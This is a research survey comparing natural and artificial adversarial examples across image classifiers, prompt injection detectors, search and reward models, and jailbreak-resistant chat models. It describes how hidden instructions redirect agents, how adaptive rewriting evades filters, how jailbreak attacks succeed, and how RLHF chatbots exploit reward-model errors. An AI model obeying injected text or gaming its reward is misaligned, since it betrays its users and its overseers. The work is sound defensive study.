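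Used alone, the classifier's gradient tends to add an invisible pixel perturbation to the generated picture, which would make it an artificial adversary. Collins and colleagues therefore averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, such as crops and rotations. These changes usually destroy a precise pixel pattern but leave a visible feature intact. The team kept $\mu$ at 0.2 because higher values sometimes added an actual banana or replaced the burger with one.

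The table gives results for attacks aimed at ResNet-50. The second column is the average of the published success rates for the eight other classifiers. The next two columns give results for defences that alter the image before ResNet-50 classifies it. DiffPure adds noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove it.

| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 (%) | Fooled other classifiers (%) | After crops, rotations and greyscale (%) | After DiffPure (%) | Seconds per image |
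|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 21.9 | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack, a stronger pixel attack | 100 | 8.2 | 79.4 | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| NatADiff, random target class | 96.9 | 51.8 | 85.7 | 56.3 | 103.1 |
| NatADiff, similar target class | 99.3 | 64.3 | 96.6 | 71.3 | 103.1 |

Natural and artificial attacks were about equally successful against ResNet-50. Against the other classifiers, the pixel attacks added little to the 5.7% error rate on unaltered photographs, while NatADiff succeeded more than half the time. Two of the eight classifiers had been adversarially trained on pixel perturbations, but the version of NatADiff that used similar target classes still fooled them 65.3% and 66.8% of the time. Pixel training evidently gave them little or no protection against these images.

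However, some of this transfer may not come from the attack. The 5.7% error rate is for real photographs, and classifiers may do worse on any image from Stable Diffusion. In a smaller test with 50 images, Collins and colleagues reduced the classifier's guidance to a tenth of the highest strength they tried, and the other classifiers still got 26% to 38% of the images wrong. The attack's effect could therefore be considerably smaller than the gap between 5.7% and 64.3%. Measuring the error rate on Stable Diffusion images made without any attack would show how much smaller.

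The images' labels mostly stayed correct. When 22 people looked at 60 images each, they saw the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. This check covered only 148 easily recognised categories. The version with similar target classes often turns one breed of dog into another, and few people could tell whether such a picture's label is still correct.

It is less certain whether the pictures resemble natural mistakes. Collins and colleagues measured their statistical distance from ImageNet-A, a collection of known natural mistakes. Pictures with random target classes had a distance of 77.3, compared with 94.7 for ordinary photographs. But pictures with similar target classes, which fooled the most classifiers, had a distance of 95.9, so they were no closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs were.

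Other diffusion attacks mix the two kinds of adversary. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) first adjusts the numbers that represent the class name in Stable Diffusion's prompt until the picture misleads the classifier, then adds pixel noise within a fixed limit. Classifiers mislabeled 79% of the resulting images, well above the rate for an earlier method that only adjusted the prompt and whose pictures gradually stopped showing the right object. Since the second stage is an ordinary pixel attack, the improvement isn't evidence that natural adversaries have become stronger. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) directly changes the compressed code from which a diffusion model's decoder builds the image, which avoids training a generator or running the full diffusion process. It also reports strong transfer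 to other classifiers.

### Training on generated images in 2025 and 2026

Researchers could settle the question about defence by training one copy of a classifier on diffusion-generated adversaries and another on pixel attacks, then testing both copies against both kinds. Recent work covers only parts of this experiment. Collins and colleagues tested existing classifiers but trained none on NatADiff's pictures. The study of AI-image detectors compared both kinds of training data but tested only generalisation.

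*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds images generated by diffusion models to the training data and also has the classifier learn from the diffusion model's internal representations. The adversarial training still uses small pixel changes, and the two additions together consistently improved robustness to such changes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The generated images were not chosen for their ability to fool a classifier, so the result shows that realistic images can improve pixel-based adversarial training, but not that natural adversaries can replace it.

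Replacing PGD with NatADiff would also make training much slower. At NatADiff's speed, a single graphics card would take about 60 days to make one adversary for each of 50,000 training images, compared with about four hours for PGD.

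## Paraphrases and embedding perturbations in prompt injection detection

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the two kinds of training data directly in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. They trained one copy of a prompt injection detector on naturalistic adversaries and another on artificial ones, then attacked both. The two copies balanced usefulness and security almost equally well, with a small advantage for the one trained on naturalistic examples. However, the main test attack resembled the naturalistic training data, and a different attack might have shown a larger difference between the copies.

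### A detector that reads the surrounding text

An AI agent is a language model that acts for its user through tools, such as an email account or a banking app. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bill, hoping the agent will follow them. A detector can scan the text first and delete any sentence that looks malicious.

Whether a sentence is malicious often depends on where it appears. A request for payment belongs in a bill that the user wants to pay, but not in a hotel review. Most earlier detectors judge the untrusted text without considering what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues' detector, CAD (context-aware detection), also uses the user's request and the surrounding text.

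CAD starts with an encoder, a model that turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Let $\phi$ be the encoder, $q$ the user's request, $s$ the full text and $s_{-j}$ the text without sentence $j$. CAD represents the sentence as

$$x_j = \phi(s_j) \,\Vert\, \bigl(\phi([q;s]) - \phi([q;s_{-j}])\bigr)$$

where $\Vert$ joins two lists end to end. The first half is the embedding of the sentence alone. The second half measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of everything else. Each half has 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network $g_\theta$ reads all 2,048 and estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious. Liu and colleagues trained only this small network and left the encoder unchanged.

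The researchers had a language model write the training data, using examples from a test suite as a guide. The model produced harmless documents, user requests and malicious instructions separately, and the researchers inserted the instructions at random points in the documents. This gave them 24,665 labelled sentences.

### Two sources of adversaries

After ordinary training, Liu and colleagues trained the small network for three more passes on a mixture of original and adversarial examples, minimising

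$$\alpha \, L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss on the original examples and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the adversarial ones. The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much the adversarial examples count. The experiments tested nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.4 for each source of adversaries.

The artificial adversaries are perturbed embeddings. For each malicious sentence, the researchers run essentially one round of PGD on its embedding, starting from a small random offset. Each number in the embedding can change by at most a quarter of the average magnitude of the numbers in its half of the embedding. The researchers recompute the perturbations as the network changes, so these adversaries adapt to the detector. But the resulting embeddings may not correspond to any real sentence.

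For the naturalistic adversaries, a language model rewrote each malicious instruction up to 21 times, three times in each of seven styles, such as polite prose or a numbered checklist. The researchers generated these paraphrases once, before adversarial training began, and never adjusted them to fool CAD. They discarded malformed and duplicate rewrites but relied on the language model to preserve the attacker's goal.

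An attacker could send these paraphrases, so they are feasible, but it is less clear that they look natural. The researchers told the language model not to blend the instruction into the document, and some of the styles, such as a code comment, would stand out in a bill. The experiment is therefore a better comparison of feasible and infeasible training data than of natural and unnatural wording.

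### Blunt and subtle attacks

Liu and colleagues used two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel and workplace chat on Slack. AgentDyn has longer tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life, with tools and attack goals that were not in CAD's training data. Clean utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so an injection that gets past the detector can still fail.

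The fixed attack is a blunt, handwritten command. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on CAD, built the adaptive attack in *AutoDojo*. A language model rewrites the injection over six rounds, given only the success rate of each earlier version. The rewritten injections usually look more like ordinary text than the handwritten command does.

The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and DataFilter remove suspicious text, as CAD does, while Progent and DRIFT restrict what the agent may do. This version of CAD has had no adversarial training.

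| Defence | Clean utility (%) | Success of fixed attack (%) | Success of AutoDojo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo** | | | |
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| **AgentDyn** | | | |
| None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| PIGuard | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
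| DataFilter | 40.0 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| DRIFT | 18.3 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| CAD | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

The blunt command works better than AutoDojo on an undefended agent, but AutoDojo works much better against PIGuard and DataFilter. Ma and colleagues explain that subtle injections are less effective as instructions, which matters most when no filter removes the blunt ones. In one test against PIGuard, they gave the rewriting model extra information, including the filter's scores. AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because the model tended to produce text that passed the filter but no longer got the agent to act.

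These results support Gabriel and colleagues' view that the evaluation setting determines how weak naturalistic adversaries are, but they do not isolate the effect of naturalness, because AutoDojo optimises its injections and the fixed attack does not. Ma and colleagues also barred AutoDojo from returning any of the injections it started with, whereas a real attacker could use whichever kind worked better.

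### Nearly the same trade-off

The next table shows how adversarial training changed CAD. Attack success is for AutoDojo, and the results for the hardened versions are averages over three training runs.

| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Embeddings: clean utility (%) | Embeddings: attack success (%) | Paraphrases: clean utility (%) | Paraphrases: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo** | | | | |
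| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 | 7.6 | 58.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| **AgentDyn** | | | | |
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 36.7 | 8.6 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.001 | 27.3 | 10.7 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.005 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 24.7 | 6.9 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
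| 0.05 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Up to a weight of 0.01, the two methods perform almost the same. Paraphrases usually keep slightly more utility, but their lead at 0.01 on AgentDojo is 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for the embedding result is ±2.4 points. The methods were also close at this weight when the agent ran on two other language models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, paraphrases kept about one point more utility on AgentDojo, and with Qwen3-235B, embeddings kept 2.5 points more.

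At higher weights, paraphrases reduce utility far more than embedding perturbations do. But the same weight may not produce the same amount of hardening in both methods, so this doesn't make paraphrases worse training data, and it is fairer to compare the methods at similar utility. On AgentDojo, paraphrases with a weight of 0.05 gave 41.7% utility and no successful attacks, while embedding perturbations with a weight of 0.4 gave 41.5% utility and 2.1% of attacks still succeeded. Developers who use paraphrases do have to choose the weight more carefully. On AgentDyn, an agent trained with paraphrases at a weight of 0.1 completed no tasks but still carried out 1.2% of the attackers' goals.

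On AgentDyn, the adversarial examples should hardly matter at a weight of 0.001, yet utility is nine points lower than without adversarial training and attacks succeed more often. The cause may be the three extra passes of training, which the version with a weight of zero didn't get. The baseline figure may also be too favourable. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold for deleting a sentence from 0.5 to 0.75, which should only let more text through, average utility fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. It is therefore safer to compare the two hardened versions with each other than with the original detector.

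### Large differences between domains

The averages hide large differences between kinds of task. The table shows results for paraphrase training against AutoDojo.

| Domain | Clean utility (%): $\alpha$ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Attack success (%): $\alpha$ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.2 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Slack | 66.7 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
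| Travel | 50.0 | 30.0 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GitHub | 50.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Shopping | 20.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Daily life | 40.0 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

In banking, training with a weight of 0.05 stopped every attack without reducing utility, though with only 16 tasks, each task accounts for about six points. On GitHub, the same weight removed nearly all of the agent's utility and still let some attacks through. Similarity to the training data can't fully explain the difference, because the data also imitated travel tasks, where utility collapsed. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the weight separately for each use.

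The lost utility probably comes from over-defence, in which the detector deletes harmless sentences that the agent needs. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) lists over-defence as an important limitation of such detectors and cites earlier evidence that a classifier trained only on injections can learn to treat their vocabulary as a sign of malice. CAD was also trained on harmless sentences, but all its adversarial examples were malicious. Zhu and colleagues' toxicity detector had a similar problem until they added harmless adversarial examples. Training CAD on legitimate requests rewritten in the same seven styles might help similarly.

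### Weak attacks as training data

Liu and colleagues regard their paraphrases as far weaker than the adaptive attacks used in testing, based on how they made the paraphrases rather than on a measured success rate. Training on them with a weight of 0.01 still halved AutoDojo's success rate on AgentDojo, so an adversary evidently doesn't have to be optimised against a detector to be useful for training it.

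The test favoured the paraphrases. AutoDojo's rewriting model chooses from a short list of strategies that includes fluent prose and invented dialogue, which are also among the seven training styles. The perturbed embeddings don't imitate any style of writing, so it is more surprising that they did almost as well.

One possible explanation is that both methods mainly teach the network to classify a wider range of embeddings around known injections as malicious. This differs somewhat from making the detector stricter. On AgentDojo, moving the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75 left AutoDojo's success rate between 7% and 8%, while adversarial training reduced it much more. Training on randomly perturbed embeddings would show whether the gradient step contributed anything.

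CAD's design may also have suited this kind of training. Because the encoder is frozen, a paraphrase can fool the network only by changing the same 2,048 numbers that the perturbations change. Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment lacked this overlap, and CAD did not need the conserved features that helped Tong and colleagues' PDF detectors. The result may not carry over to a larger classifier, or to one whose encoder is also trained.

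The AgentDojo results are also not fully independent of CAD's training data, because the language model that wrote that data was given 5 of AgentDojo's 21 attack goals and 7 of its 57 user requests as examples. AgentDyn is the more independent test, and hardening hurt performance more there.

A stronger attacker might also do better than AutoDojo did in six rounds. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. They also note that an attacker can start again whenever a developer retrains a detector. The best protection, they found, came from systems that control where an agent's instructions and data may come from.

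Experiments on chat models suggest that an artificial test attack could have changed the result. Xhonneux (2024) reported in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that training chat models on perturbed embeddings also protected them against attacks made of real text. *MixAT* (2025) compared this method with paraphrase training in models that should refuse harmful requests. On one of them, Zephyr-7B, a paraphrasing attack succeeded 2.5% of the time after paraphrase training and 25% or 40% after embedding training, depending on the version. But an attack that adds an optimised and often meaningless string to the request succeeded 55% of the time after paraphrase training and 5% or 12.5% after embedding training.

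Neither method protected Zephyr-7B against a varied set of attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the harmful requests after paraphrase training and on about 70% after embedding training. *MixAT* combined the methods by perturbing the embeddings of paraphrases, which lowered the figure to 15%.

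## Word swaps, injections and paraphrases in search and reward models

Paraphrases were about as good as perturbed embeddings for training the prompt injection detector, but they helped little in training models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training on crude misspellings or gradient-guided word swaps protected these models better against fairly natural word swaps than training on paraphrases did. The natural swaps needed more edits than gradient-guided swaps to fool search models, but only about half as many to fool models that score answers, which partly contradicts the claim that natural attacks are weaker.

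### Models that score text

A text scoring model gives each text a number instead of a label, and other software uses the numbers to rank the texts or choose between them. A retriever turns a search query and every passage in a collection into embeddings, then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. A reranker processes the query together with each of the top passages to improve their order. A reward model takes a prompt and a chatbot's answer and estimates how good the answer is. Developers use its scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to write answers that score well.

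For search, Tamber and colleagues edited passages that people had judged irrelevant to a query. An attack succeeded if the edited passage ranked first. For reward models, they edited an answer that the test data marks as worse than another answer to the same prompt, and the attack succeeded if the edited answer scored higher than the other one.

The crudest attack inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or repeats, deletes or swaps words. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and in this version the new tokens need not make sense. The most natural of the swapping attacks takes its replacement words from a language model, as BAE does. All three use beam search. At each step they keep the 16 best versions of the text and try 16 edits to each, for up to 512 steps.

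Another attack, sentence injection, adds an unrelated sentence from a web page or Wikipedia without changing the original wording. For this attack, the researchers started with a relevant passage or a good answer and counted any rise in its score as a success.

### How many edits each attack needed

Nearly every swapping attack eventually succeeded, so the number of edits is a more useful measure than the success rate. Tamber and colleagues counted each failed attack as 512 edits. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, excludes the failed attacks.

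| Model | Attack | Success (%) | Average edits | Average edits when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Crude edits | 99.7 | 62.7 | 61 |
| | HotFlip | 100 | 16.2 | 16 |
| | Language model's swaps | 100 | 33.9 | 34 |
| Reranker | Crude edits | 94.2 | 122 | 98 |
| | HotFlip | 97.9 | 61.8 | 52 |
| | Language model's swaps | 93.8 | 87.6 | 60 |
| Reward model | Crude edits | 93.3 | 97.9 | 68 |
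| | HotFlip | 95.3 | 93.8 | 73 |
| | Language model's swaps | 99.3 | 48.6 | 45 |

On the retriever, HotFlip needed half as many edits as the language model's swaps. On the reranker, HotFlip led mostly because it failed less often; when the two attacks worked, they needed similar numbers of edits. On the reward model, the language model's swaps were clearly the strongest attack by either measure.

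One possible reason is that people prefer well-written answers, so a reward model learns to give low scores to the gibberish that HotFlip produces. A retriever mainly has to match topics, and a few related words can do that even in a meaningless sentence. But the three models also differ in size and design. The retriever has about 110 million parameters, the reranker 600 million and the reward model 3 billion, so the kind of task may not be the cause.

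Size alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Tamber and colleagues also attacked another team's reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The language model's swaps needed the fewest edits at every size, averaging 111, 180 and 118, compared with 230, 308 and 166 for HotFlip. All of these reward models were built on Llama models, so other families might behave differently.

### Natural swaps that add up to unnatural text

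Even when each new word fits its sentence, many swaps together can produce nonsense. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attack edited the second half of a passage about trees. It made 113 swaps in those 50 words, changing each word more than twice on average. The result includes the phrase "rats rapidly begin craving coffee". It is easier to read than HotFlip's version, which contains "elusive roots handcuffs the beat", but it is clearly not an ordinary passage about trees.

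Tamber and colleagues did not ask people to rate the texts, so the ranking by naturalness is based on how the attacks work and on a few examples. The success rates are also a poor guide to how well an attacker would do if the text had to stay natural, because that attacker could make far fewer changes. Success depends heavily on the size of the search. Against a retriever trained on crude edits, crude edits succeeded 78% of the time with the full search but 9% with a smaller one that stopped after 128 steps.

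It is also uncertain whether these swaps are valid attacks, because the altered answer may deserve a higher score. In another example, the prompt asked for a guide to building a program that generates racial slurs, and the rejected answer provided one. After 195 swaps, the later steps were garbled warnings, including a statement that generating racist content is illegal. The first five steps were still there, so the answer was still bad, but a reward model could reasonably score it higher than before. The researchers note that some of the single swaps that raised a score may also have been reasonable in context.

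### Inserted sentences

Adding a random sentence raised a relevant passage's score 31.2% of the time on the retriever and 21.1% on the reranker. On the reward model, it raised a good answer's score only 2.3% of the time. These rates are not comparable with those for word swaps, because any rise in score counts as a success and because the attack doesn't search for a sentence that works. A spammer could do that by trying many sentences and keeping the best.

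The inserted sentence usually reads naturally on its own, though it may look out of place in the passage. One example adds an advertisement for a health product to a passage about caffeine in medicines. Search engines have to handle this kind of text in practice, so it is more realistic than a passage with 113 swapped words.

In an earlier study, *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) came close to testing the effect of naturalness directly. They put three copies of the search query at the start of either a real but unrelated passage or a string of random words. Averaged over five retrievers, the real passages ranked first in 16% of cases and the random words in 37%. The gap was smaller for four rerankers, at 24% and 29%. The inserted text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the text around it. Unlike the random words, the real passages had topics of their own,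 which probably competed with the query and lowered their scores.

Chatbots that judge relevance had a different weakness. OpenAI's GPT-4o never gave the top score of 3 to an irrelevant passage containing the whole query. But when Tamber and Lin added a random sentence to the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave the passage a 3 in 53.2% of cases. Whether that is an error is debatable. The passage still answers the query, but the scoring instructions reserve 3 for passages dedicated to the query and suggest 2 when the answer is hidden among other text.

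### Which training data protected against which attack

Tamber and colleagues trained copies of each model on different kinds of examples. For crude edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, they changed each training text $x$ once to get $x'$ and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$w \, \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty applies only when the change raises the score. For paraphrases, they penalised any difference between the two scores, using $w\,(s(x') - s(x))^2$. If a text scores 2.0 and its altered version scores 1.5, the penalty is zero for a misspelling but $0.25w$ for a paraphrase. They also trained models with one round of PGD on the word embeddings.

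The combined method used crude edits, HotFlip swaps, inserted text and PGD. It left out paraphrases because they had helped little on their own. The table gives results at medium training strength. A model is more robust if attacks on it need more edits and succeed less often.

| Training | Edits needed by language model's swaps: retriever | Reranker | Reward model | Success of inserted sentences (%): retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
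|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 |
| Crude edits | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 36.2 | 90.9 | 65.8 | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 |
| Inserted text | 33.9 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 34.1 | 87.5 | 61.3 | 29.6 | 21.1 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 44.0 | 116 | 83.1 | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

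For all three models, training on crude edits and HotFlip swaps helped more against the language model's swaps than training on paraphrases did. Paraphrases made practically no difference for the retriever or the reranker. Even the better methods only slowed the attack, which still succeeded on 92% to 100% of texts after combined training.

None of the training methods that change words or embeddings reliably protected against inserted sentences, and training on crude edits made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated this vulnerability in the reranker and the reward model and reduced it by two-thirds in the retriever. It also protected the reward model well against word swaps, but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them.

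Combined training gave the broadest protection, although specialised training sometimes protected better against the attack it targeted. HotFlip needed 178 edits to fool the reranker trained on HotFlip swaps and 151 to fool the one given combined training. Combined training did little harm to ordinary performance. The average score on standard tests rose by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker, and fell by 0.4 for the reward model.

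How paraphrases compare with crude edits depends partly on training strength, which has no common scale across methods. At the lowest strength, the reward model trained on paraphrases withstood an average of 59.8 of the language model's swaps, compared with about 52 or 53 for the models trained on crude edits or HotFlip swaps. At the highest strength, the averages were 53.5 for paraphrases, 106 for crude edits and 140 for HotFlip. Stronger training therefore helped the models trained on artificial examples but not the one trained on paraphrases.

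### Why the paraphrases may have helped so little

A language model wrote the paraphrases and was told to keep the meaning, tone and even the errors of the original. Nobody selected the paraphrases that fooled the scoring model, whereas HotFlip chooses its swaps to raise the score. The comparison was therefore between deliberate attacks and mostly harmless rewrites, as well as between artificial and natural text. The inserted sentences weren't selected either, but their penalty, unlike the paraphrase penalty, counts only the ones that raise the score, which has a similar effect to selecting them.

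Tamber and colleagues also didn't train any model on the language model's swaps. These would be the obvious naturalistic training data to compare with HotFlip's, and training on them might well have protected best against the same kind of attack.

In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained search models on passages with synonym swaps. An attack that swaps up to 20 words for synonyms raised the rank of 92.1% of passages on an ordinary BERT model. Training on randomly chosen synonyms lowered this to 63.2%, and training on synonyms chosen to fool the model lowered it to 55.1%. Random swaps provided most of the benefit, but they may have had more training data. Keeping the adversarial synonyms but changing the loss to require that the whole ranking stay the same lowered the success rate to 36.1%, so the choice of loss mattered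 more here than whether the swaps were adversarial. The researchers tested the defence only against synonym swaps, so the results don't show whether it protects against other attacks.

### Reward models under attack from a chatbot in training

In RLHF, a chatbot can become the reward model's adversary without anyone intending it, because training reinforces high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. These answers are usually fluent, so RLHF tests whether mostly artificial training data protects a reward model against a naturalistic adversary.

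Tamber and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either an ordinary reward model or a robust one that had undergone combined training. A language model then judged the resulting chatbots' answers against each other. With medium-strength combined training, the judge preferred the robust reward model's chatbot in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Chatbots trained with robust reward models also drifted less, which suggests that they exploited fewer of the reward models' errors.

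The medium-strength reward model was also more accurate on ordinary tests (67.8% compared with 66.9%), which could account for some of the improvement. But a version with stronger adversarial training scored only 67.1% and produced equally good chatbots. The improvement is small, and no people judged the answers. The experiment also didn't include reward models trained on only paraphrases or only artificial examples, so it can't show which part of the combined training helped.

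### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

The combined training for scoring models left out paraphrases, but they are central to the combined training for chat models in *MixAT*. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a harmful request $x$, the attack used in training can produce anything in the set

$$\bigl\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\bigr\}$$

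where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the embedding perturbation $\delta$. By default, half of the training batches use paraphrases and the other half use the original requests, with perturbations added to both.

The table shows how often at least one of several attacks got a model to comply with a harmful request. It also shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, which measures whether training has made it refuse too much.

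| Model | Harmful requests, at least one attack succeeds (%): paraphrases | Perturbations | *MixAT* | Harmless requests answered (%): paraphrases | Perturbations | *MixAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 77.5 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.0 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 71.6 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 92.0 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

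Neither kind of example was consistently better alone, but every model was far more robust when trained on both. Paraphrase training had the advantage of keeping the models helpful. All four answered at least 98% of the harmless requests before adversarial training, but three answered fewer than half after *MixAT*.

A small share of paraphrases provides most of the benefit. When training used no paraphrases, at least one attack succeeded against Zephyr-7B on 75% of harmful requests. When a tenth of the batches used them, the figure fell to 22.5%. With larger shares, it varied between 5% and 20% without a clear trend. Training on perturbed paraphrases also worked better than training on paraphrases and perturbations separately, which left the figure at 22.5% for Zephyr-7B and 37.5% for Llama3-8B.

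These differences are partly noise. The main tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points. When the researchers generated attacks three times against the same perturbation-trained Zephyr-7B, the totals were 70%, 40% and 55%. For *MixAT*, they ranged from 12.5% to 17.5%, so its large lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Its robustness didn't extend to a newer attack, however. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested a version of *MixAT* that also trains on optimised, often meaningless strings. They also trained Llama3-8B, with and without embedding perturbations, on prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes prompts that might plausibly have come before it. In the table, "random alterations" is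 an attack that keeps making random changes to a prompt until one works.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Success of diffusion prompts (%) | Success of random alterations (%) | At least one attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| *MixAT* with optimised strings | 77 | 2 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts | 23 | 88 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts with perturbations | 32 | 0 | 36 |

Training on either artificial perturbations or the more natural diffusion prompts alone failed against the other kind of attack, but combining them gave fairly good protection against both. The diffusion prompts had an advantage in this test because the same generator supplied the training data and one of the attacks. Hu and colleagues call these prompts natural because language models assign them high probability, not because people rated them natural, and they acknowledge that the writing quality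 varies.

In their last experiment, they generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful request and trained one model on the 16 that worked best against the original model and another on the 16 that worked worst. When both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of attacks with diffusion prompts and the second 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per request gave 46%. Tamber and colleagues didn't select their paraphrases, and choosing ones that fool the scoring model might have improved their results. But the worst prompts may have failed because they were garbled or had little to do with the harmful request, in which case the gap reflects the prompts' relevance as well as their ability to fool the model.
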